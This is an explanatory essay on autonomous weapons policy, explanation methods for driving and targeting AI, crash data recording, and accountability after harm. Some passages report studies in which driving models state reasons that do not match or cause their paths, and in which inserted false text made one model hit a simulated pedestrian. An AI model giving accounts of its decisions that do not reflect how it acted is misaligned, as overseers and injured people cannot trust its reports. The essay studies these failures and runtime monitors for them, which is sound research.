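The United States and Russia want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists accused both countries of blocking stronger language and blamed Russia most for obstructing the week's talks. China has previously supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly, for example as weapons that nobody can switch off, that the ban would not cover most systems now in development. In 2023, India voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on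 autonomous weapons, considering a binding treaty premature.

States do not even agree on the phrase for human control. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. The US directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight". An officer who sends a drone to search a valley for ten minutes has probably exercised appropriate judgement under the American wording, if the search was well planned. States disagree about whether she has meaningful control over an attack on a target she never saw.

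The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement in 2028 as well. The majority could instead negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That treaty now has more than 160 members, many of which have destroyed their stockpiles. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can count mines in a warehouse but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software chooses targets.

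## What explanations of AI decisions can show

An inspector who obtained a drone's software could read the list of objects it can attack, but could not see why its network labels one object a propane tank and another a garden shed. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining such decisions. Nearly all of them produce an explanation, but it is hard to tell whether it reflects how the network made the decision and whether it helps the person who asked.

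### Who needs an explanation

After the Cruise crash in San Francisco, different people needed to know different things. Cruise's engineers needed to find the step that had led the robotaxi to pull over so they could change it in every car. The remote assistant needed to know within seconds that someone might be under the car. Investigators had to establish what caused this particular movement and check the answer against the car's records instead of relying on the company's account. The injured woman had reason to want to know, in ordinary language, whether the car should have stayed where it was and who was responsible.

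An engineer can use an explanation method that is right only most of the time. If it points to the same flaw in 800 of 1,000 needless stops, that flaw is worth investigating. But an investigator or an injured person needs to explain a single decision, and a method that is wrong in one case out of five may be wrong about that one.

### One braking decision, explained four ways

Suppose a car brakes hard as a man steps onto a zebra crossing. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that its network adds the evidence from the man, m, to the evidence from the painted stripes, s, and caps the total at 1:

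B = min(1, m + s)

The car brakes if B is above 0.5. In this scene m = 0.9 and s = 0.8, so B = 1. The network has an unnoticed fault. The stripes alone are enough to make the car brake, so it will also stop at empty crossings. Real networks are more complex but can have the same fault.

A heat map colours each pixel by its influence on the output. The simplest version measures influence by the gradient ∂B/∂x_i, the rate at which B changes as pixel x_i gets brighter. Here m + s is 1.7, far above the cap, so a slight change to any pixel leaves B at 1 and every gradient is zero. In a real network the gradients would be tiny rather than zero, and display software often rescales the colours, which can make tiny differences look vivid. A later method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients as the image changes gradually from blank to complete. It would assign 0.53 to the man and 0.47 to the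 stripes. These figures are more informative, but they do not show that either the man or the stripes would have been enough alone.

Heat maps also show which parts of an image affect the network's output, but not what the network detected there. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of a photograph of a husky whose heat map for the label "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the one for "transverse flute".

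Another method is to remove part of the image and run the network again. The car still brakes when only the man is removed (B is 0.8) and when only the stripes are removed (B is 0.9). Removing the man exposes the fault, because the car brakes for an empty crossing. But somebody who removes one thing at a time and looks only at the decision might conclude that neither the man nor the stripes mattered.

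When an object is removed from an image and the gap is filled with a grey rectangle, a network may react to the rectangle because its training images contained none. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used image-editing software that fills the gap with plausible background and also erases the object's shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes in which traces remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

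An object's earlier influence on the car also matters. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) counts an object as a cause of the car's present behaviour if its absence throughout the previous two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. Manalu and colleagues edited the images but left the record of the car's earlier motion unchanged. If the car had already begun to slow down for an object, that record could have kept it slowing after the object was edited out.

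A third approach is to search for the smallest change that alters the decision. To keep the car from braking, m + s has to fall from 1.7 to 0.5. The change could be to remove the man and weaken the stripes by 0.3, or to remove the stripes and weaken the man by 0.4.

Both changes add up to 1.2, so neither is smaller. Both explanations are true, and a company could publish whichever sounded better. If the search is allowed to alter any pixel, it tends to find a faint pattern that no real street would contain, much like the patterns attackers design. Engineers therefore restrict it to realistic changes, such as moving the man back to the kerb, but then it can find only the kinds of change they thought of.

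In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this kind for people affected by automated decisions. They suit a refused loan because the applicant may be able to act on the explanation. If a pedestrian is told that the car would have stopped if she had worn a lighter coat, the explanation may be true, but it wrongly places the blame on her.

Finally, the driving model can give a reason in words. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes in camera images and produces both text and a path to drive. Its text here might be "braking because a pedestrian is entering the crossing". This describes the scene correctly and would satisfy most passengers, but it hides the fault, because the car would have braked without the pedestrian. The model has learned to write sentences that resemble the reasons in its training data, and such a sentence need not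 have affected the brakes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that some produce the text and the path side by side from the same visual features, so the path need not depend on the text. One motive for this design is that writing out reasons takes too long for real-time driving.

### How researchers test faithfulness

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published two tests of heat maps. If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning disappears. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. In the other they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

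When the researchers randomised the network's upper layers, the maps from plain gradients changed, as they should. So did the maps from Grad-CAM, which builds them from one of the network's later layers. Guided backpropagation produces much sharper pictures, but its maps stayed almost the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without having learned anything. People find such pictures convincing because the outlines follow the objects in the photograph.

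A map that passes these tests depends on the network's weights, but it may still be wrong. In 2021 Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that some of the failures might come from the image tasks Adebayo's team had chosen rather than from the methods.

When a driving model gives its reasons in words, checking that the car does what the text describes is not enough to show that the model chose its path for those reasons. As Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, the text and the path may both respond to the same pedestrian without either affecting the other. They also distinguish faithful reasoning, which reports how the model chose the path, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful.

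A stronger test is to overwrite the text and leave the images alone. If the text really determines the path, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" should make the car turn right. Rewording alone can shift the path slightly, however, so Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of a paraphrase:

effect of meaning = D(path after changed text) − D(path after paraphrase)

D is the average distance between points on the new path and the matching points on the original. The effect of blanking out the cameras serves as the reference for judging whether another effect is large.

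### Driving models that state their reasons

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber AV Labs (2026) overwrote the text of three driving models in a simulator. One model, ORION, looked faithful at first because its driving matched its text 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. However, the text's effect on ORION's driving did not come from its meaning. On an empty road, inserting a text that had earlier accompanied braking shortened the path planned for the next three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres.

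Manalu and colleagues found a similar pattern in ORION and another model, AutoVLA. AutoVLA's path matched the direction stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes. But across the two models, changing the meaning of the text moved the path only about 3 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did.

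Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chip company Nvidia, behaved quite differently in the simulator. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted text about a stopped car while the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. When they put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text claiming that the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four runs, although it had always stopped without the false text. It crashed in three runs out of four when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, and never crashed when a stopped car blocked the lane.

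If the text a model gives as its reason controls the car, it can explain what the car does, but an error in the text can also affect the braking. If the text doesn't control the car, errors in it are harmless, but it is useless as an explanation. Nguyen's team call this a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. They warn that their measurements for Alpamayo are probably upper limits, because the model was trained on real roads and the simulator's images were unlike its training data.

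Tests on recordings of real roads support that warning. Of the changes Manalu and colleagues made to Alpamayo 1.5's text, rewriting the stated decision had the largest effect. It moved the path by 0.64 metres on average, compared with 3.28 metres when the cameras were blanked. In a single scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the model's text with reasons for several incompatible manoeuvres, and the path did not change. One scene is not enough to overturn the simulator results, but all three findings would make sense if the text matters mainly when the images are unfamiliar or ambiguous.

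Even without editing, Alpamayo 1.5 often does something other than what its text describes. When the text described a move to the left or right, the path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. The real mismatch is probably smaller, because Manalu's team judged direction by the sideways position of the path's end point. On a right-hand bend, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up to the right of its original heading.

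In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) judged 150 of the same model's outputs by hand. A third of the stated reasons were unreliable, mostly because the images did not support them. One output gave a vehicle directly ahead as the reason for keeping a distance, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable reasons, 26 did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

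These results suggest that verbal reasons could be useful even if they are not faithful. A runtime monitor could slow the car whenever the text and the path disagree. If it judged every mismatch correctly, it would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms. The automated monitors that Yu and colleagues built were less accurate, and nine unsafe paths from deliberately varied scenes are too few to predict how a monitor would perform in ordinary traffic.

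Manalu's team also erased the object that a model had named as its reason. The new text never mentioned the missing object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always follow the new text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) suggests one possible reason. It compared driving models trained with and without various kinds of information. Leaving out the written reasoning barely changed their planning scores, but leaving out the car's own motion and its navigation goal cut them sharply. A model that received only those data, with no camera images, scored as well as a full model or better. A model that relies on those data could write about pedestrians while mostly continuing the car's previous movement. But the experiment compared differently trained models, so it doesn't establish how any one of them uses its text.

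A model can drive better without giving better reasons. In the study by Foutter and colleagues, a rater compared 200 pairs of Alpamayo outputs from before and after a final stage of training. The paths often improved where the reasons had stayed the same or got worse. The team then trained a model with a reward for reasons that fit the scene, the path and one another. The new model responded 1.6 times as strongly as an existing model to edited images of rare situations. This suggests that developers can strengthen the link between reasons and driving, but the reward measures consistency, which can't prove that the reasons caused the driving.

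Chembu and colleagues compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how often a model correctly answered questions about causes and how large the errors in its planned paths were. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. This is a reason not to treat good answers as evidence of good driving, but it does not show that the two are unrelated.

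### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A faithful explanation does not always help the person who receives it. In 2015 Jeamin Koo and colleagues put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. Drivers who heard only the reason for the braking ("obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the messages more than those who heard only what the car was doing ("the car is braking"), who drove poorly. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. Because the messages were accurate, the experiment shows the value of true warnings but did not test whether drivers would notice a false one.

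In 2024, Robert Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people simulated rides in which some of the car's explanations contained errors. The driving was identical, but people rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations were wrong. Their reaction was sensible, since a car that misdescribes the road may also misperceive it. But it also means that people judge driving partly by the car's explanations, so fluent explanations could lead them to trust a car that drives badly.

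A 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues found that danger in a military task. Students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, the students distrusted it, even when it was reliable. If the researchers explained why it might make mistakes, the students seem to have excused those mistakes, and they trusted the aid and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve that trust.

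A simulation study by Julia Wright and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory had more encouraging results. Sixty people guided a convoy while software suggested changes of route. Participants who could see the software's reasons were less likely to accept bad suggestions uncritically, but uncritical acceptance rose again when the researchers added further detail that was hard to interpret.

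Explanations may be more useful when they give people something they can check. For a building on a target list, the date it was last checked would be more useful than "because it is a naval headquarters", although the date explains nothing about the network. None of these studies measured how many real errors an experienced targeting officer or remote assistant would catch.

### The case for interpretable models

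Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models they can understand from the start. A separate explanation cannot match the original model in every case, because it would then be the same model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a reader cannot tell which cases those are. She also disputed the belief that understandable models must be less accurate. For data such as criminal records, where each entry already has a meaning, short lists of rules often predict about as well as complex models.

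Rudin's argument is strong for software that ranks targets. An officer could read a short scoring rule and see that it ignored the age of a record, or that a man had a high score because he often changed phones. The argument is harder to apply to camera images, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself. Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images, but recognising a bird is much easier than driving through a city.

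A car's designers could still have the detector pass the planner a list of objects that people can inspect, and have the planner apply written rules to that list. This would make it possible to find faults, but it would not ensure that anyone found them. The two design decisions behind Uber's prediction error in Tempe were readable, but they stayed in the software until after the crash.

Seeing how a model works can also make people less likely to notice its errors. In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output more easily than those who saw only the output, but they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. Rudin's case is therefore stronger for engineers and auditors,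 who have time to study a model, than for an officer with a few minutes per target.

### When tested reliability is enough

The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in 2019, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. London argued that patients can reasonably accept a treatment without an explanation if careful trials show that it helps, and that the same should apply to opaque software.

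Relying on the crash record instead of an explanation works fairly well for a driverless taxi service in a city where its cars have already driven tens of millions of miles. If that record is good, a passenger gains little from a heat map. The record is weaker evidence when the software or the conditions change, because it then describes a different system or task. An engineer who knew that the detector relied on dry road markings would have reason to expect trouble in snow before the first crash.

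Reliability is much harder to establish for weapons, because tests are few and opponents adapt. That gives more reason to understand what a detector responds to. But an opponent can exploit a weakness that an explanation misses as easily as one that a test misses, so a heat map that looks sensible cannot replace the missing tests.

### What the Red Cross and the Pentagon ask for

Two policy demands that sound like calls for explainable AI differ in what people must be able to explain. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, while the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can explain and audit.

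The ICRC's wording concerns a weapon's effects. An officer sending a drone over a valley could largely meet it without any explanation method if she knew which lorries were there, how often the detector mistakes them for military trucks, and in what conditions that rate rises. A similar requirement for a driverless car would be that its operator can state where and when it is likely to fail. Waymo would have struggled to do this for construction zones. Under the Pentagon's wording, much depends on who counts as relevant. If engineers count but the launching officer does not, a weapon could satisfy the directive even if the officer does not understand how it works.

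Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that both organisations risk overrating explainability. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain little or no AI. Their users need to know when they work and when they don't, but not why. When a system is opaque, Wood argues, explanations mostly help designers and people investigating unwanted behaviour. Soldiers benefit more from training with the system until they can predict what it will do. He adds that people may underestimate how likely a system is to make mistakes because it is explainable, a worry that the camouflage experiment supports.

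The Patriot shootdowns fit much of this argument. Patriot's readable rules helped the inquiry afterwards, but they did not help the crews, who had never heard of the system's known errors. A driver supervising a Tesla is in a similar position. A prompt warning that glare has blinded a camera would help her more than a description of the network's layers.

Explanation can, however, help with prediction. Training teaches soldiers how a detector behaves with the decoys they practise on. If an enemy introduces a new decoy that fools the detector, someone who understands what the detector responds to may foresee the failure, while soldiers relying on experience alone will discover it only afterwards. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith. The officer who launches a drone may be satisfied if it is predictable, but a family whose lorry it destroys can still reasonably ask why it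 targeted that lorry.

### Treating machines like working dogs

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, builds on the training argument and suggests that people should at first treat opaque autonomous systems somewhat as they treat dogs, and think of themselves as handlers instead of users. A handler cannot inspect a dog's brain, but she trains with the dog, learns what distracts it, decides when to release it and is responsible for the result. Wood argues that the word "handler" makes this responsibility easier to trace.

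He also distinguishes kinds of trust, drawing on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. People may trust something because it is capable and reliable, or because it seems sincere and ethical. A weapon that hits every vehicle regardless of nearby civilians earns only the first kind of trust. One that often holds fire may be less reliable at striking but more morally acceptable. Trust also depends on the mission, since a lethal drone that a regular army trusts may be useless or even harmful to peacekeepers.

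Wood and Rebera similarly argue for relying on people's practical judgement, which they think no rulebook can replace. They also treat judgement as a resource that can run out. This matters for targeting staff, because an officer may judge the first file of a night shift much better than the fortieth.

The comparison with dogs suits a small team that works with the same surveillance drone for months. It is less apt for single-use attack drones, although practice with one carries over to the next because copies of the same software behave alike. A dog also shows when it is tired or confused, whereas the US Air Force's experimental targeting program reported high confidence while most of its answers were wrong. Operators also cannot recall a drone beyond radio range the way a handler can call back a dog within earshot.

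The nearest equivalent of a handler on the road is the driver of a Level 2 car, who may learn over months that it makes mistakes at a certain junction. But most drivers receive no such training, and dangerous errors may be years apart. A driverless taxi has no handler aboard, and pedestrians near it have had no chance to learn how it behaves.

Wood hopes that people will eventually regard these systems as collaborators rather than artefacts. That hope is hard to reconcile with his concern for responsibility, since people usually share blame with a collaborator. Software updates are a more immediate problem because they can change the behaviour of every drone in a unit overnight, whereas a dog's habits do not change that quickly. Handlers would then need to train with the system again before using it, and commanders who want the update because the enemy has changed its decoys may not be willing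 to wait.

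## Reconstructing a decision after harm

To explain a single decision by a network, an investigator needs the input the network received and the software that processed it. After a crash or a mistaken strike, often nobody has kept both, or the organisation that has them will not share them.

### What an investigator needs

For a driverless car, the sensor data show what the car could have detected. The software version, including the weights and the map, determines how the car interprets those data. Waymo's cars behaved differently around school buses after the release of 20 August 2025, so an investigator who tested an older version might miss the fault. The internal outputs (labels, confidence scores, predicted paths and the chosen plan) show at which stage the error began. Records of human inputs should cover the pedals, the steering and any remote assistant, including what the assistant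 saw on screen.

These records also need a common clock. If the clock on a remote assistant's computer is half a second ahead of the car's, the logs may show that the car moved before the assistant replied, even if it moved just afterward.

For a target list, an investigator would need the database as it stood that day, the software's ranking, and a record of what each reviewer opened and for how long.

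### Crash recorders and their gaps

Most new cars carry an event data recorder. Under the US rule, it stores the car's speed, accelerator position and brake use twice a second for the five seconds before a crash, along with the force of the impact and the state of the seat belts and airbags. A rule from December 2024 extends the pre-crash recording to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, but it does not apply before September 2027.

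This recorder suits a car with a human driver. In the Tempe crash, it would have shown the car travelling at about 72 km/h and hardly braking, which could indicate either a distracted driver or faulty software. Investigators learned about the changing labels from Uber's own logs.

UN Regulation 157 also requires a "data storage system for automated driving". It records when the driving software switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a serious fault. These records mainly show whether the person or the software was driving.

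| Record | US crash recorder | UN storage for automated driving | Developer's own logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and braking before impact | Yes | No | Usually |
| Whether the software was driving | Not required | Yes | Usually |
| Software version | Not required | Yes | Usually |
| Camera or lidar data | No | No | Sometimes |
| Labels, scores and predicted paths | No | No | Often |
| A remote assistant's view and reply | No | No | Sometimes |

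Storage costs explain only part of these gaps. Eight two-megapixel cameras taking ten pictures a second produce about 480 megabytes of uncompressed data every second, so no car can keep all of it for long. But a list of 100 detected objects, at 100 bytes each, takes up 0.01 megabytes, and saving a new list ten times a second would fill only 360 megabytes an hour. Regulators could require cars to save these lists at little expense. The lists would not show a pedestrian the detector missed, so an investigator would still need the images from at least the last half minute before the crash.

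A recorder that saves data only after an impact misses violations that don't involve one. When a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus, its crash recorder stores nothing. Even hitting a pedestrian may not slow a car abruptly enough to trigger the recorder.

Investigators depend heavily on the manufacturer for evidence. In its review of 956 Autopilot crashes, NHTSA studied video, crash recorders and data logs for 446. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives and had video and logs for only some, according to an agency document reproduced by autoevolution.

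Decisions by attack drones are harder to reconstruct. The computer from the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia was readable, but no one has published a record of its last detections. A recorder tough enough to survive the explosion would add weight, and the enemy might find it first.

### Replaying a scene with one change

Suppose a driverless car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist at night, having begun to brake only 0.6 seconds before impact. An investigator feeds the logged sensor data into the same software version and checks that it brakes at the same moment. If it does not, something is missing from the log. She then reruns the data, changing one thing each time.

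| Change | Braking begins before impact | Distance left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 seconds | 8 metres |
| Cyclist wears a light jacket | 0.6 seconds | 8 metres |
| Software brakes without waiting for several frames to agree | 0.8 seconds | 11 metres |
| No glare from an oncoming car | 2.1 seconds | 29 metres |

The car needs about 14 metres to stop, so of these changes only removing the glare would have prevented the collision. The investigator has identified a cause without knowing what any weight in the network does. She still does not know why glare leads the network to make errors, and the engineers who have to repair it would want that explanation.

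Small timing differences during replay can change the software's output, so she should run each version many times. Once the car behaves differently from the log, the logged images also stop matching its position. After one second of braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car is 3.5 metres behind its logged position, and the cyclist might have reacted to the braking. From then on she needs a simulator, which makes the result less certain, so replay is most reliable for the first decision that changes.

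It also matters how much an investigator changes at once. When Uber reran the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, the new version avoided the pedestrian, but so much had changed that the result could not show which correction had prevented the collision.

Sometimes any one of several changes would have prevented the harm. In the Cruise crash, the car should have stayed where it was if its software had recorded a frontal impact, or if its map had been right. Both errors were causes, and no replay can determine how to divide the blame between them. Outsiders can't run these replays unless the company gives them the software and the logs.

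### Tesla's withheld crash narratives

Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA if an automated system of Level 2 or higher was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The agency publishes the reports, which include a written narrative. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the Level 2 reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, and has withheld the narrative in 99.9 per cent of them. In virtually all of them, it also withholds the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. Tesla's customers probably drive more miles using such systems, so its large share of the reports does not show that its systems are more dangerous.

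Lambert's counts come from NHTSA's public files, in which a marker replaces withheld text. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the marker means that the company has claimed confidentiality, not that the agency has accepted the claim. Other fields stay public, including whether video exists, so a reader can learn that a camera filmed a fatal crash but not what happened in it. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) describes two cases in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the public cannot tell whether the software or the driver had stopped the cars.

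When The Washington Post sued for the data, Tesla opposed their release, arguing that rivals could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reports. In April 2026 a federal judge largely agreed. According to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026), the judge ruled that the narratives and version data are confidential because disclosure would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown this for the data on operational design domains.

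The argument has some force, because a rival could learn from thousands of narratives which situations Tesla's software handles badly. But a safety researcher would need the same information to notice that an update had made the cars worse. The regulator receives the full reports, though not always promptly. With *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported many crashes several months or more after they happened.

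In May 2026 Tesla showed that it can publish such narratives by releasing all 17 it had filed for its robotaxis. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces them. In six of the crashes, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In five, the software drove into a stationary object, such as a chain or a pole, and in two a remote operator was driving. Withholding the narratives had concealed both the software's mistakes and evidence that other people caused many of the crashes. Tesla still withholds Level 2 narratives, including those for four crashes of Cybercab prototypes with test drivers in September 2026, according to AutoGuide.

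### The strike in al-Qaim

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg later that month that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets (The National, *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*, 2024). She said the software found possible targets but did not verify them, and that a human checked every step involving AI (Bloomberg, 2024).

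One missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, in western Iraq, and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had played a part. A Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

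Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concludes in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the military is not keeping records of its targeting assessments. This is plausible, but the records may exist and the spokesperson's office may have been unable to find them. The first answer is also weak evidence that AI was not involved. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, says those assessments have not examined the technology used to choose targets.

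Nothing published shows that software caused al-Rawi's death. He was a bystander, and the missile could have killed him even if the car had been the right target. But if the military cannot tell which strikes involved AI, it cannot compare their error rate with that of other strikes. A line in each target file naming the software that suggested the target would be enough to start. Such a record seems feasible, since the agency that adopted Project Maven has since created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI.

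### What aviation shares and what armies can keep secret

Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries investigate serious airline accidents to prevent new ones, not to assign blame. The country that built the aircraft takes part, and the final report is normally public. An airline can therefore correct a fault that killed another airline's passengers. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976.

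US law bars aviation accident investigators from releasing cockpit voice recordings, though they may publish relevant parts of the transcript. It also keeps their findings on probable cause out of lawsuits for damages. These protections encourage people to cooperate with investigators. Driverless-car companies could similarly share a description of each dangerous scene without revealing their weights or training data. A rival could then test how its own software would handle a pedestrian trapped under a car. This would only work if companies reported honestly, which Cruise did not do after its crash.

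Airlines often fly the same types of aircraft, so one airline's accident report is directly useful to another. Car companies use different software and compete partly on its safety, so they have less reason to share their reports.

Armed forces have better grounds for secrecy. They can justify withholding which decoys fool a detector, how far a sensor reaches, or which informant identified a building, because an enemy could use that information at once. An enemy would probably gain much less from knowing whether software suggested a target two years earlier, or how old a record was. After aircraft accidents, the US Air Force already runs one investigation that takes confidential testimony for safety purposes and another that produces a public report. A similar arrangement for mistaken strikes might have allowed the Pentagon to publish the basic facts about Minab while keeping the rest of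 its report secret. Independent reviewers with security clearance could examine the secret part.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what they can control and foresee, but the maker of a learning machine cannot fully predict its behaviour, and the operator cannot control it at each moment. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought it unfair to blame programmers who had warned of the risk or commanders who could not have predicted the attack, and pointless to punish a machine. He held that someone must be responsible for deaths in war, and so concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

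The usual reply is that using an unpredictable machine is itself a decision. Designers are responsible for the training data, the tests and the warnings they give. A commander is responsible for sending a drone over a town when she knows it mistakes some civilian lorries for military ones, even if she cannot know which lorry it will hit. Operators are responsible for the checks they had the time and information to make. A non-binding principle from a UN group of government experts, quoted in Just Security's *Investigating (Mis)conduct in War is Already Difficult*, likewise states that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

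This reply works well when somebody knew of the risk or should have known, but less well for criminal punishment, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If a designer, an analyst and a commander each make a small mistake, a family may die without anyone having committed a crime. That can happen without AI, but opaque software and missing logs make it harder to establish who knew what. According to Just Security, the laws of war require states to suppress violations but do not prescribe how to investigate them, which leaves armed forces great freedom in judging themselves.

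Blame can also fall too heavily on a human operator who had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone." After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, but Uber had chosen the braking delay and supervised her poorly.

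### How a jury divided the blame

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through a junction at about 100 km/h. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV. The car hit the SUV, killing her and severely injuring him.

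Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Together, these sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

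The jurors could divide the blame without an explanation of the network's weights, because they could judge Tesla's decisions about where Autopilot worked and how it monitored drivers. Logs still mattered, and the plaintiffs' expert recovered data from the car's computer that Tesla had said it could not find. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) accuses the company of trying to hide crash data from the court, but Tesla denied doing so deliberately.

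The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July it filed a brief that supports Tesla and objects to a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief for Tesla, arguing that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Three state attorneys general want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share of it (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

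Al-Rawi's family has no comparable way to get a jury trial. The main US law that lets people sue the government for negligence excludes claims arising in foreign countries. The family received a two-line letter of condolence and, according to his brother, no compensation from the US military.
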